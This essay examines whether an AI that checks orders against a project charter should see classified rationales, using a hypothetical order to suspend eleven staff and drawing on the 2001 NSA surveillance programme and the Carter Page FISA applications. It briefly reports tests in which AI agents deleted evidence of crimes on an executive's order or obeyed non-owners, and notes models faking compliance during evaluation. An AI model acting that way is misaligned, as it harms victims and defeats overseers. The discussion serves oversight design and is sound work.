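# Giving a charter-checking AI access to the classified reasons behind an order

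## Orders whose reasons are secret

The charter of an AI project is its written rules on what the project may do and who may give it orders. Several researchers want AI systems to put such rules, or the law itself, ahead of the wishes of whoever is in charge. A system built that way has to check an order before acting on it. For most orders, it only has to compare what the director asks for with what the charter allows. The check is harder when it depends on classified facts, because a director may have an excellent reason for a drastic order but no permission to share that reason with the system.

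The acting AI carries out orders, and the checking AI, or checker, decides beforehand whether an order is legitimate under the charter. The secret rationale is the classified facts and legal reasoning that someone offers to justify an order. The acting AI can do its job without seeing the rationale, but it is much less clear whether the checker can. How much seeing it matters for the checker depends on what the check is for.

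### Why bind an AI to rules rather than to its leaders

Leaders depend on staff, who can refuse their orders. In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably averted something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026). Forethought, a research organisation, worries that AI will remove this check, because once AI systems do the work of officers and officials, nobody will be left to refuse or delay an unlawful order.

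Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take over a state, gives a longer version of the argument. The argument does not assume that anyone is planning a coup at the start. In one scenario, an AI project replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for further ethical limits, but management refuses because these would hurt productivity. The system will now obey a legal but disastrous instruction, such as one to build a hidden loyalty to one executive into the next generation of models. One proposed remedy is a rule that AI should not help executives undermine their board's ability to oversee them. All of this is scenario and argument about systems well beyond those of April 2025, and Forethought acknowledges difficulties. An AI may lack the context to judge whether an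 action is illegal, which is a reason to give it more information. But military leaders could also use AI to craft justifications that persuade military AI systems to support them, so information that comes from the leader is suspect.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), an article in the Fordham Law Review, proposes that AI agents in high-stakes government work should be loyal to their principals only within the law, and should refuse illegal acts even on instruction. It calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen". It argues that states now control themselves largely through the people they employ. Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, civil servants have a right of uncertain extent to refuse them, and both have reason to fear prosecution. An AI agent has no such fear. Unless its designers build in respect for the law, its main reason to obey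 the law is to keep its principal out of trouble, and that reason disappears whenever the principal is unlikely to face consequences. Suing afterwards is a poor substitute, because immunity doctrines shield much of what governments do. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) applies this argument to a hypothetical from a US Supreme Court dissent, in which a president orders the commando unit SEAL Team Six to assassinate a rival. Human soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse, but a team of loyal AI agents might go ahead. The paper proposes that Congress fund government AI agents only on proof, before deployment, that they follow the law.

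Some real AI systems refuse harmful orders, but others comply. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a test in which a chief executive orders an AI agent to delete messages that contain evidence of fraud and of violence against a whistleblower. In one response, GPT-5.2 tried to summon help for a possibly injured employee. Other agents deleted the messages, some after reasoning openly about the crimes and deciding that the executive's order came first. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people who did not own a set of agents asked them to run commands, transfer files and retrieve private emails. The agents mostly complied if the request did not look harmful, even when it had no clear rationale. Neither test shows how a system trained for a government project would behave, but they do show that refusal cannot be assumed. The second result is more worrying here because suspending an account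 or copying a folder also looks harmless.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks law-following AI is legally workable, since Spanish and British law already recognise entities, such as certain investment funds, that bear duties without being legal persons. But she has technical doubts. A model may learn to look compliant during evaluation and behave differently once oversight weakens, which she calls "performative compliance". She also points out that an agent that follows the letter of the law can look for loopholes, while one that follows its spirit must make the contested value judgements that the proposal was supposed to avoid. Both points also apply to charters, and they are good reasons not to rely on a charter-checking AI as the only safeguard. They are not reasons to prefer an AI loyal to its leaders, because that loyalty would have to come from the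 same unreliable training methods and would be dangerous if the training succeeded.

A charter is needed alongside the law mostly because many dangerous orders are legal. Forethought notes that some steps towards a coup may not be illegal, so someone has to prohibit them separately, and a charter is one place to do that. Someone must still interpret the charter. If the AI follows the intentions of the people who wrote the charter, those people hold too much power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If it relies on its own reading, someone may exploit a clever loophole. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the AI predict how a court would rule, but many rules that bind the executive will probably never come before a court, and secret orders must be among the least likely to get there. O'Keefe and colleagues also leave open whether a president's authority to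 interpret the law for the executive branch would clash with an AI that rejects the president's interpretation. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the risk that AI enforcement of law hands unprecedented power to the people who control the agents, and a charter-checking AI would do little to restrain someone who can retrain it.

### Clearance, need-to-know and compartments

A high rank does not entitle a person to read every secret. A clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a given level. To read a particular secret, the person must also need it for a task, a condition known as need-to-know. Some secrets are also kept in compartments, which are sets of secrets open only to people admitted by name, whatever their clearance. So an analyst with the highest clearance who works on shipping cannot look up who is spying inside a foreign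 ministry, and a colleague who does work on that ministry may not have been admitted to the compartment that holds the spy's name.

A checker's access to classified reasons can also be revoked. The US statute on access to classified information, as published by GovInfo, calls for minimum standards under which executive-branch employees who lose access are told why and can respond. It also preserves an agency head's power to deny or terminate access where national security requires it. If the same power applied to a checker, an agency head could end its access while it was reviewing that agency head's own order.

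A charter-checking AI's best claim to see the classified reasons behind an order is need-to-know, since it must judge the order and the reasons bear directly on that judgement. This is also the weakest point in its case, because the director can answer that the AI doesn't need to know the reasons if a cleared human can read them and report the conclusion. The dispute over access then depends on whether the AI can rely on that person's report.

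There may be nobody outside the project to take the dispute to. Miller Center's *Losing public law values* says that in national security work the executive has broad flexibility and limited duties to give reasons. AI tools add to the problem by moving power from agency lawyers to engineers and making it less clear who is responsible for an error. Forethought adds that legislatures often lack the access or the capacity to investigate, and that government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data on how officials use their systems.

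### One order with two explanations

Suppose a project director orders the acting AI to suspend eleven employees' access, copy their files, and not tell the project's oversight board. Two of the eleven work for that board. The director cites a classified intelligence report that one of the eleven serves a foreign state. The checker has not seen the report.

Every part of the order makes sense if its purpose is to catch a spy. The report may identify only a group that includes the spy, or investigators may want to hide which person they suspect, so all eleven lose access. Copying the files preserves evidence that the spy could otherwise delete. The board cannot know yet because two of its people are on the list, and a careless remark would warn the suspect. The threat is also plausible, since Forethought counts foreign adversaries among those who might insert secret loyalties into a project's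 models.

The order would make just as much sense if the director were seizing control. The eleven would be the people most likely to object to what the director plans next, and their files would show what they know and whom they have told. Locking out the two board employees, who are the board's best source of information inside the project, would keep the board uninformed and gain the director days or weeks. The intelligence report may be invented, or it may be genuine and the director may be using a real spy as an excuse to remove ten other people.

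A little probability shows why the wording of the order cannot settle the matter. By Bayes' rule,

odds of spy hunt to seizure, given the order = odds beforehand × (chance of this order in a spy hunt ÷ chance of this order in a seizure).

If a spy hunt and a seizure of power would produce this order about equally often, the fraction in brackets is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Suppose the checker starts out 90% confident that the director is honest (an invented figure, and probably a contentious one). It is still about 90% confident after studying the order, and thinking harder about the same few lines will not help much. Approving the order then carries a 10% chance of helping a takeover, while refusing it carries a 90% chance of protecting a spy.

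The law does not obviously help either, since employers can ordinarily suspend access to their own systems and copy files held on them. Not telling the board is the part that looks wrong, and it conflicts with the rule against helping executives escape their board's oversight. But a real spy hunt might require that secrecy, at least for a while.

### Refuse, rely on attestation, or read

A checker that approved the order on the director's word alone would provide no check. Its other options are to refuse the order, rely on someone else's attestation, or read the secret rationale.

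A wrongful refusal, in which the checker blocks a legitimate order, does little harm to the checker but can seriously harm an honest project, for example by leaving a spy with working credentials. Any foreign intelligence service that learned of a fixed policy of refusing orders based on secret grounds could also exploit it. Forethought warns that overly cautious rules greatly reduce productivity, which makes them harder to adopt and easier for a power-seeking leader to remove. If a checker has obstructed two or three real spy hunts, the director may soon remove it and can cite those failures as a respectable reason.

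Under attestation, a trusted person or body states that the order is legitimate without showing the secret rationale. This has the large advantage that only people who already hold the secret see it. But the checker's verdict can be no better than the attester's judgement, and trusted people have vouched for bad claims before. The main danger is that the checker approves an illegitimate order, so it matters a great deal who attests and who chose them. In the example, the oversight board is the obvious candidate, but the order excludes it.

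Reading the rationale gives the checker the facts it was missing. Governments already run AI on classified networks, but someone must still decide that this system may see this secret. The system may then retain the secret or leak it. Reading the rationale also doesn't guarantee a better verdict, because whoever supplies it is also the one whose order is under review. A forged or slanted intelligence report could make the checker wrongly confident, which would be worse than leaving it in doubt.

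Attestation and reading can be combined, but the combination adds less protection if both tend to fail on the same orders. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes layered safeguards for AI agents, explains that if safeguards fail independently, the probability that an unlawful act passes all of them is the product of the probabilities that it passes each. With made-up numbers, if an attester and a checker each wrongly approve one illegitimate order in ten, both would approve only one in a hundred. A secret rationale is an obvious source of correlated failure. If the attester and the checker rely on the same forged report, the true figure may be close to one in ten again.

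### How little exists on the question

Nobody appears to have published a proposal or trial in which an AI reads classified reasons to decide whether an order is legitimate, though a government could have tried it in secret. O'Keefe and colleagues end with ten research questions on law-following AI, but none concerns an agent without access to the facts it needs to judge its case. Forethought asks that any government-led AI project include "oversight mechanisms that work under classification constraints" but doesn't specify their design.

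The closest work concerns machines that confirm a claim without exposing the data behind it. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* describes a hypothetical mechanism that confirms whether a surveillance system targets only the suspects named in warrants, without disclosing operational details or intelligence sources. A Lawfare article on a possible AI treaty between the US and China describes cryptography that could support such checks. One party runs agreed code on its private data and shows the other a result that the other can verify. This works well for questions that can be stated exactly in advance, such as whether every target appears on a warrant. But deciding whether an intelligence report justifies withholding information from a board requires someone to weigh the report, and proof that the right code ran on the right file does not show that the file's contents are true.

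*Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* also argues that if a government blocks a check that demonstrably protects its secrets, the refusal reveals as much as the audit would have. The same inference about the director is only as strong as the checker's protection against leaks, because a director who keeps the report from a checker that might leak it could simply be doing the job properly.

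## What an outside attestation can establish

If the checker isn't allowed to read the intelligence report, someone who already has access could read it and vouch for the order. How much the checker learns from this depends on who signs, what they read first, what exactly they assert, and what happens to them if the assertion is false. A note from the director's own lawyer that "the order is lawful" is weak evidence, because the lawyer works for the director, may have read only a summary, has used a very broad word, and will probably keep the job whatever comes out later. An inspector general, who investigates an agency from inside but with some independence from its head, could give stronger evidence by stating that she read the whole report on Tuesday, questioned the officer who wrote it, and found that it puts the spy among the eleven employees. She could be wrong, but an investigator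 could check these specific claims.

Bayes' rule applies to the attestation as it did to the order. An attestation should change the checker's assessment only if it would be harder to get in a seizure of power than in a spy hunt. The director's lawyer would probably sign in both cases, so that signature would be weak evidence.

### Origin, procedure and reasons

An attester can vouch that the order came from the named official, that the official took the required steps, or that the reasons for the order are sound. If she doesn't specify which, the checker may assume that she has judged the reasons when she has checked only the order's origin or the procedure.

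An order's origin is the easiest thing to prove. The director holds a private key, which is a secret number, and software combines it with the text of the order to produce a digital signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the text, and the check would fail if a forger had swapped even one name on the list of eleven. A valid signature therefore shows that someone holding the director's key approved these exact words. But nobody doubted that the director sent the order, and a director who was seizing power could also produce a valid signature.

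Checking whether an order followed the required procedure takes more work, but often doesn't require access to the secret. If the charter requires the security office to open a case and a second official to agree, for example, a clerk can look up whether both happened. This catches a director who skips steps, but not one who controls the people who carry them out. Procedural claims can also be false. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, told the court that oversees this kind of surveillance that every phone number on an "alert list" had met a test of reasonable suspicion. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that this was wrong. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General, in *2009 Joint IG Report on the PSP Annex Vol. II* (2009), nobody had applied the test to most of the numbers.

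Only a person who has read the reasons behind an order can vouch for them, and that person must judge whether the source is reliable and whether the threat justifies the measures. A signature scheme or checklist cannot replace that judgement.

### Why attestation might be enough

An outside attestation need not give another reader access to the classified reasons. This limits the risk of exposure, because secrets spread even when their owners try to contain them. The White House tightly controlled access to the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme, but officials had briefed about 3,000 people on it by January 2007, according to the national security blog emptywheel's *Working Thread, NSA IG Report* (2013). Giving a checking AI access would add another reader, and nobody yet knows how to predict its leaks.

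A human signatory, unlike a checker, can be punished for a false statement. A court can jail her, and her employer can dismiss her or revoke her clearance. She can also investigate by phoning the report's author, or notice that a colleague seems uneasy, while a checker sees only what someone gives it.

Suitable institutions already exist, at least on paper. *DoD* (2017), from the US science policy group FAS, describes a Pentagon directive that gives the department's senior intelligence overseer "complete and unrestricted access" to information on its intelligence activities, including the most tightly compartmented programmes. The directive also bars agency heads from punishing people who report activities they reasonably believe to be questionable. FAS adds that outsiders cannot easily tell how well the system works. Still, an overseer with these powers would be a far better attester than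 a lawyer who sees only what the director hands over.

There is a serious case for relying on an outside overseer's attestation if the overseer reads everything, has no stake in the outcome and writes a precise finding. Letting the checker read the file too may then add little and create a new risk of leaks.

### How a good attestation would run

No government appears to have published a procedure for attesting to an AI, so the design here is a proposal assembled from existing practice.

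The charter would name the attesting offices before any dispute arose and choose ones with different bosses. One might be the inspector general of the agency that produced the report, and another a cleared lawyer who answers to the legislature. The director could not replace either. Each would receive the full file, have the right to request documents outside it, and answer the same written questions before conferring with the other. Each signed answer would list what the official had read and what she had requested but not received.

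The signatories could also sign a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short string that software computes from the text and that changes if anyone alters a word. Mixing in random data prevents anyone from using the fingerprint to test guesses about what the file says. The checker learns nothing secret from it, but an investigator can later confirm that both signatories read the same file and that nobody has since replaced it.

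The checker also has to know about refusals to sign. Suppose each lawyer in a department has a one-in-ten chance of passing a particular bad order, and their mistakes are independent. A director who quietly asks ten of them has about a 65% chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the director shows the checker only that approval, the checker sees a qualified lawyer's signature and doesn't learn that other lawyers refused.

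If an honest mistake can end a career, nobody will sign anything, including the orders that would catch a real spy. Penalties should fall on signatories who knowingly assert something false or claim to have read what they did not, and someone the director cannot influence should impose them. Approval should lapse after a couple of weeks unless the signatories review the evidence again, because the reason for keeping a board uninformed can expire.

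### The surveillance programme of 2001

In October 2001, about three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept communications into and out of the United States without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act ordinarily required. The NSA also collected records of telephone calls and internet traffic in bulk. The programme, known as the President's Surveillance Program or Stellar Wind, relied on attestation for years. The inspectors general of five agencies reviewed it in 2009. According to the New York Times summary reproduced in *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009), from Nancy Pelosi's office, the programme received too little legal review when it began.

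David Addington, counsel to Vice President Dick Cheney, drafted the authorisation. John Yoo, a deputy in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which tells the executive branch what the law allows, wrote the legal opinions. Until he left in May 2003, Yoo was the only OLC lawyer with access to the programme, and his own supervisor was never given access. Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the first authorisation on 4 October 2001, the day he learned of the programme. Yoo had by then written about a hypothetical surveillance programme, but he did not finish an opinion on the real one until 2 November. In that opinion he acknowledged that it had skipped the office's usual review and that the programme was hard to reconcile with FISA, but he argued that the Constitution did not let the Act restrict the President in this way.

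So the attorney general vouched for the programme's legality four weeks before anyone had written down why it was legal.

The NSA's lawyers also reached their conclusions quickly. emptywheel's *The Magic Lawyering Behind Stellar Wind* (2015) quotes the NSA inspector general's account. Robert Deitz, the agency's general counsel, told its director, Michael Hayden, on 5 October that the authorisation was lawful and that the Supreme Court would probably agree, though not unanimously. Deitz used a secure telephone to consult the lawyer responsible for NSA interception, but "talked around" the details because that lawyer had no clearance for the programme. The lawyer concluded on 9 October that the authorisation was lawful, two days before he received his clearance.

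Deitz also asked to read the OLC's opinion. Addington refused but read him a few paragraphs over a classified telephone line, as emptywheel notes from a draft of the inspector general's report. In December 2003 the NSA's inspector general and deputy general counsel tried again through Patrick Philbin at the Justice Department. Addington came to the meeting unexpectedly and told them that any request had to come from Hayden himself. The inspector general had not been given access to the programme itself until August 2002. The agency doesn't seem to have regarded this as a crisis. According to the draft report, quoted in Daily Kos' *They don't need no stinking memos*, Hayden, the lawyers and the inspector general agreed that they did not need the early opinions to carry out the order, although seeing them would have helped.

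The telephone companies knew even less. In its first letters to them, dated 16 October 2001, the NSA said that the President had authorised the request with the attorney general's legal concurrence. The OLC had not yet produced an opinion on the programme.

The President renewed the authorisation every 30 to 60 days. For the first year and a half, the CIA prepared a memorandum on the terrorist threat for each renewal. The CIA director's chief of staff then added a paragraph, originally supplied by the White House counsel or Addington, recommending that the President authorise the surveillance. The OLC reviewed the memorandum to decide whether the threat still made warrantless searches reasonable under the Constitution, and the attorney general signed under the words "approved for form and legality". When a CIA lawyer thought a draft was too weak, he asked for more threat information or for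 changes, and no CIA director ever withheld a signature.

Each of the 43 authorisations got its legal signature, so a signature couldn't help anyone tell a sound renewal from a bad one. The signatures also added far less independent checking than you might expect from their number. The companies relied on the attorney general, and so, in part, did the NSA. The attorney general relied on the Office of Legal Counsel, where for the first year and a half the only lawyer who could examine the reasoning was the man who had written it.

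Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, who took over the OLC in 2003, reviewed Yoo's work and found parts they could not support. The Week's *How the NSA won its war* recounts that in March 2004 James Comey, then acting attorney general, objected to the bulk collection of internet data. The President renewed the programme anyway, and the White House counsel signed in the attorney general's place. According to the NSA inspector general, this was the only one of the 43 authorisations that the attorney general did not sign. A few days later the OLC told the deputy attorney general in a three-page memorandum that it had only begun its analysis. It could support some kinds of collection, but it did not yet have a supportable argument for something that is blacked out in the released text, presumably the internet data.

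The President's authority for that collection ended the same month. The collection resumed only after the surveillance court signed an order in July 2004 that specified the data links and how many people could see the data. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) completed a new opinion in May, *Review of the Legality of the STELLAR WIND Program* (2004). According to its contents page, about seventeen pages on the programme's history, its operation and the office's earlier opinions come before the legal analysis. The NSA had access to this opinion, though by its own account it could comment on the draft only two days before the OLC finished it.

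The attestation that failed came from signatories who mostly had not read the reasoning and could not easily find someone who had. Philbin, Goldsmith and Comey, officials inside the same department who read the reasons and were willing to withhold approval, corrected the error. The failure therefore does not by itself show that the checker should read everything. Much of the programme continued after the new review. A checker that asked only for a senior lawyer's approval would have accepted the White House counsel's signature, while one whose charter named the attorney general would have noticed that the attorney general's signature was missing.

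### Officers bound by opinions they cannot read

The NSA's position was not unusual. Monroe's *The Office of Legal Counsel* describes the OLC as a kind of small supreme court inside the executive branch, whose opinions bind its agencies. Some opinions are classified, and the office withholds others or publishes them years later. Elizabeth Goitein, whom Monroe cites, calls the result "secret law". The usual defence, that some opinions contain facts the public should not have, is reasonable, but it does not explain why the NSA's own cleared lawyers could not read the opinion on a programme the agency was running.

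The OLC also has two conflicting jobs, judging the law independently and giving presidents advice they can use. According to Monroe, Goldsmith worried enough about the office's earlier legal interpretations to draft three resignation letters. The advice also gives some protection to officials who rely on it. Officials generally aren't civilly liable unless they violate a right that a reasonable person would have known about, and an official with an OLC opinion can plausibly claim that she did not know. Monroe also relays an argument that formal written opinions, unlike brief advice over the telephone, stop recipients from exaggerating a careful analysis or hearing only the parts they like.

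Soldiers are in a worse position because they face punishment for guessing wrong. In *(Un)lawful Orders*, Ghiotto argues that a legal justification from the president gives an order a "gloss of lawfulness" that officers lack the tools to see through. US military law presumes that an order is lawful, and a subordinate who refuses one "disobeys at his own peril". A court-martial gave one man thirty days' confinement, reduction to the lowest rank and a bad-conduct discharge for refusing an anthrax vaccine. A soldier who obeys an illegal order has a defence unless he knew it was illegal or a person of ordinary sense would have known. Both are harder to show when the legal opinion is secret. The soldier has never read its reasoning, so he cannot know that it is bad, and hearing that government lawyers have approved an order would reassure most people of ordinary sense. Military lawyers can advise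 him, but Ghiotto doubts that they have the authority, independence or expertise to do this well.

Ghiotto fears that the military, which should be the last check against a president's coup, could therefore end up carrying one out. A checker would avoid some of the soldier's difficulties, because its charter can drop the presumption that orders are lawful, at least for orders that exclude the project's overseers. But if the charter makes the project's legal opinions binding and lets the director keep them secret, the checker, like the soldier, can neither read nor contradict the legal approval for an order. It would be better for the checker to treat a secret opinion as evidence of what its author thinks and give it little weight until someone independent has read it.

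### What an attester would have to check about the eleven employees

Since even a genuine intelligence report could serve as an excuse for a purge, an attester would have to establish at least the following before signing that the reasons are sound:

- The report exists in the records of the agency that supposedly wrote it, and it predates the director's decision to act.
- Its claim about a spy comes from a source that the director did not supply or influence. The paragraph that travelled from the White House to the CIA and back shows why this needs asking.
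- Someone chose the eleven names by a rule that follows from the report, such as everyone who opened a particular file, and nobody who fits the rule is missing from the list. If the director's allies opened the same file and kept their access, that would be a very bad sign.
- The two board employees are on the list because of that rule and not because of what they were working on for the board.
- None of the eleven had recently objected to the director's plans or reported the director to anyone. A real spy might have done this too, so it would not prove a purge, but the checker should hear about it.
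- Investigators outside the director's control will hold the copied files.
- Telling even one cleared board member would endanger the investigation, and the secrecy has an end date.

If the attester cannot confirm one of these, she should say which, since stating only that "the order is lawful" would hide what she could not confirm. The checker could then approve part of the order, for example by suspending access and preserving the files while insisting that the board's chair be told within a week.

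Only some of these facts are likely to be in the intelligence report. The rest are in access logs, personnel records and the board's correspondence. Many of those records may not be classified, so the checker could ask for them itself while the attester reads the report.

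## What reading the rationale adds, and what it misses

An inspector general who has read the intelligence report can tell the checker that, according to the report, one of the eleven employees is a spy. The checker still has to take her word for how firmly the report supports that claim. Its author might have named a suspect or passed on a rumour that a foreign service has somebody inside the project. More detailed questions would narrow this down, but she can answer only those that someone thought to ask, and the useful ones often occur to a reader halfway through the report.

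### Four tests for a reader

If the checker can read the classified file, it can test whether the evidence supports the claim, whether the order is broader than the reason requires, whether the legal argument holds, and whether the secrecy is hiding the order from its proper overseer. The example file below is invented.

Suppose the director writes in a covering note that intelligence has confirmed a spy among the eleven. The report rests on one source, who heard from a colleague that the foreign service had recruited "someone with access to the training code". The agency rated its confidence as moderate. Access logs show forty people had that access. The report is genuine, and an attester could honestly sign a statement that it supports a concern about espionage, but it doesn't single out these eleven people. The checker would need to see how the director narrowed the forty people to eleven.

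Now suppose the source added that the spy joined within the last year. Four of the eleven have worked there for three years, so nothing in the report justifies suspending them. Each measure in the order also needs its own reason. The risk that a spy will delete evidence justifies copying files, but it does not justify letting the director's staff read what two board employees wrote to the board. The checker could propose a narrower order that suspends the seven recent arrivals, copies their files, and seals any board correspondence until an outside investigator can look at it. If the director asks an attester only whether the order is lawful, the attester might never consider a narrower order.

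The legal argument has to fit both the charter and the facts. Suppose the director's lawyer relies on a charter clause that lets the director withhold information from the board if disclosure would endanger an investigation. By reading the clause, the checker may find that it also requires notice to the board's chair within 72 hours, which the lawyer left out. The checker can also compare the legal memorandum with the intelligence report. If the lawyer wrote that two independent sources had identified the spy, and the report mentions only one, the argument may be valid but not apply to the case. Someone who saw only one of the two documents would miss this. The lawyers who found the faults in the legal opinions behind the 2001 surveillance programme could do so only after reading them.

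The checker can test whether the secrecy is justified by asking what harm each part of the file would do if the board's chair saw it. The source's identity is obviously sensitive, but the suspension of two of the board's own employees need not be hidden from a cleared chair, and those two will find out anyway when their passwords stop working. If the director has a summary with every trace of the source removed and still won't show it to the chair, protecting the source cannot be the reason. There may be another reason, such as evidence that the chair is close to a suspect, but that evidence should then be in the file. A classification stamp shows only that someone decided to classify the material, and in a seizure of power that person may be the director.

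### Turner's demand to see the legal memoranda

Companies that sell AI to governments face a similar problem. If a contract permits "all lawful use", the government's lawyers decide what the company's system may do, and their opinions may be secret. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, makes what seems to be the strongest published demand to see the lawyers' reasons, in *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026). Under his framework, a company faced with such a clause would require access to the legal memoranda that establish why the intended uses are lawful, along with any legal reviews of weapons. It would then decline any use that fails its own two standards, which require human control over the use of force and forbid profiling people who are not already specific subjects of investigation.

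Turner proposes a human review body of seven. Two or three members would hold top-secret clearances and read the classified material together with the company's general counsel. He leaves the majority uncleared to keep them independent of classification rules. The cleared members would write unclassified summaries for the rest, with their conclusion and as much of their reasoning as they could give. If the others doubted a summary, they could vote to send in a second cleared reader, possibly from outside the company, and compare the two accounts. The government could classify operational details but could not use classification to hide a contract's existence, the agency that signed it, or its stated purpose from the body.

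The four or five uncleared members still rely on attestation, though it is a good kind because the attesters have read the documents, must list what they reviewed, and can expect a second reader to check them. A legal memorandum can show what officials intend, but not what they later do. Turner would also have a neutral third party, acceptable to both sides, verify that the government kept to the agreed uses.

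The framework partly supports letting a checker read the classified reasons. Turner's readers would assess a contract over ten working days or more, while a checker might have an hour to assess an order. The readers would also have less power. They could not block a contract, and the chief scientist or chief executive could overrule their findings, although the company's AI employees would receive a yearly count of how often this happened. A checker whose approval the acting AI needs could stop the order, so its mistakes would matter more.

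### The reader sees only what someone hands over

In October 2016 the FBI applied to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for permission to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign whom it suspected of acting for Russia. The court hears only the government's side, so its judges depend on the government to include facts that weaken its own case. Four judges in turn approved the application and three renewals, which allowed about eleven months of surveillance. The Justice Department inspector general's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in them. Seven were in the first application, and the FBI repeated those in every renewal and added ten more across the three renewals.

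This happened even though more senior officials read the first application than would normally read such a document. The FBI team had left out relevant facts, which made the case look stronger than it was.

Page, for instance, had been an approved "operational contact" of another US agency from 2008 to 2013. He had told that agency about his dealings with a Russian intelligence officer, and one of its employees thought he had been candid. The FBI cited his dealings with the same officer as evidence against him and mentioned none of this. A Justice Department lawyer drafting the application had specifically asked whether Page had a relationship with the agency, but had asked the FBI team whose case was under review. The team's case agent answered that the relationship was "dated" and "outside scope", although the agency had sent the FBI the correct dates the month before.

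The question came up again in June 2017, because Page had told journalists that he had helped US agencies. The FBI agent who had to swear to the third renewal wanted a definite answer. A liaison officer at the other agency emailed an FBI lawyer that, as far as the officer recalled, Page had a past or current relationship with the agency. The FBI lawyer inserted the words "not a source" into the email and sent the altered version to the agent, who relied on it and signed. The Justice Department lawyer had received the unaltered email, but not the questions it answered, and replied that there was no need to take the matter further.

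True but selective statements can mislead a reader just as badly. Much of the case rested on reports by Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer hired by a private firm to research Trump's links with Russia. In the later renewals, the FBI told the court that it had interviewed Steele's main source and found this person "truthful and cooperative". The FBI didn't mention that the source had contradicted important parts of Steele's reports. A checker that read one of these renewals would probably count the interview as corroboration.

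The inspector general found no documentary or testimonial evidence that the case agents had meant to mislead anyone, although their explanations were unsatisfactory. He declined to guess whether the court would have refused a complete application. His findings suggest that a team convinced of its own case can give the checker a badly slanted file without intending to. A director who wanted to slant the file could presumably make it at least as misleading.

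How far a convincing file should reassure the checker therefore depends on how easily a dishonest director could assemble one. Take the earlier starting point of 90% confidence that the director is honest, or odds of 9 to 1. Suppose an honest director could produce a convincing file 95% of the time, and one who was seizing power could do it 60% of the time by choosing among real documents. A convincing file then changes the odds to

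9 × (0.95 ÷ 0.60) ≈ 14 to 1,

which is a confidence of about 93%. That is a small gain for exposing a secret. If controls on the file cut the dishonest director's chance from 60% to 10%, the same calculation gives almost 99%. An unconvincing file would tell the checker more, lowering its confidence to about 53% with the weak controls and 33% with the strong ones. All these figures are made up, but they suggest that reading is useful mainly for catching bad orders that come with bad files, unless someone other than the director controls what goes into the file.

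### What the audits of other applications found

The Page applications could have been an exception, so the inspector general audited others. The audits concerned the FBI's main control on accuracy, the Woods procedures. For every factual statement in an application, the case agent must put a supporting document in a source file, and a supervisor must confirm that it is there. The FBI introduced the procedures in 2001, after the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications.

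Auditors visited eight field offices and chose 29 applications from more than 700, by judgement rather than at random. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2020) gives the first results. The FBI could not find four of the 29 source files and did not know whether three of those had ever existed. Each of the other 25 applications contained apparent errors or statements without adequate support, about 20 on average, with fewer than five in one and about 65 in another.

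Those numbers sound worse than the eventual findings. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), the Department told the court about 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. It considered four of them material but maintained that none had undermined the court's findings of probable cause. The auditors counted another 209 statements that the source files did not support, but the FBI found support for those elsewhere in its records. Of the errors that the Department thought immaterial, 42 were wrong dates and 93 were departures from the source document. In one of the 93, the application described a target as returning from a country that worried counterintelligence officers, but the country in the source document was on a different continent.

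The material errors are closer to what a checker would need to catch. In one application, an agent reported that a target had expressed support for an organisation, but left out evidence that the target had said this to provoke the police. Another application described support for a particular group, while the source file showed support for a cause. A reader could have found both mistakes, but only with access to the source files.

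These audits don't establish that a reader is seriously misled about four times in 29 applications, because the Department graded its own errors and the inspector general did not judge which were material. The auditors also did not look for relevant facts that agents had left out, and such omissions were the worst problem in the Page applications. The Department's count includes some omissions, but nobody knows how many a search like the one in the Page case would have found.

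The audits show fairly clearly how a safeguard fails when nobody checks it. An inventory of more than 7,000 applications found at least 183 with a missing or incomplete source file. The FBI and the Justice Department had also been running their own accuracy reviews, but field offices learned in advance which application would be examined. Even with that warning, reviews of 42 applications found about 390 issues, and only three applications had none. The FBI did not use the results to assess whether its procedures were working.

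### Source files, signatures and an opposing advocate

A charter could require a source file for every secret rationale, and an AI might make better use of it than the FBI's supervisors did. Comparing several hundred statements with several hundred documents is tedious, and people can sign the form without doing it. The AI could make the full comparison for every order and would probably catch errors such as a wrong continent.

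But a source file shows only that a document supports the statement. If the statement comes from an informant, the Woods procedures require the agent to confirm what the informant told the FBI, not whether it was true. Some supporting documents are also too restricted for the case agent to put in the file. An official at headquarters confirms the fact instead, and the reader has to rely on that official's attestation.

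Digital signatures could expose some forgeries if each agency signed its documents when it created them. The altered email in the Page case would have failed a signature check if the liaison officer's agency had signed the original and the agent had run the check. But a signature cannot rule out that the agency's source was dishonest, or that the director asked a friend at the agency to write the report.

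Signatures on the documents in a file also don't show what is missing from it. The checker would need a signed index of everything the agency holds on the case, kept by a records office that does not answer to the director. It could then ask for a missing item, such as item 14, and draw its own conclusions if the director refused. In 2016 such an index would have listed the other agency's message about Page, but not anything people had said and never written down. An agency might also reasonably consider the index as sensitive as the documents.

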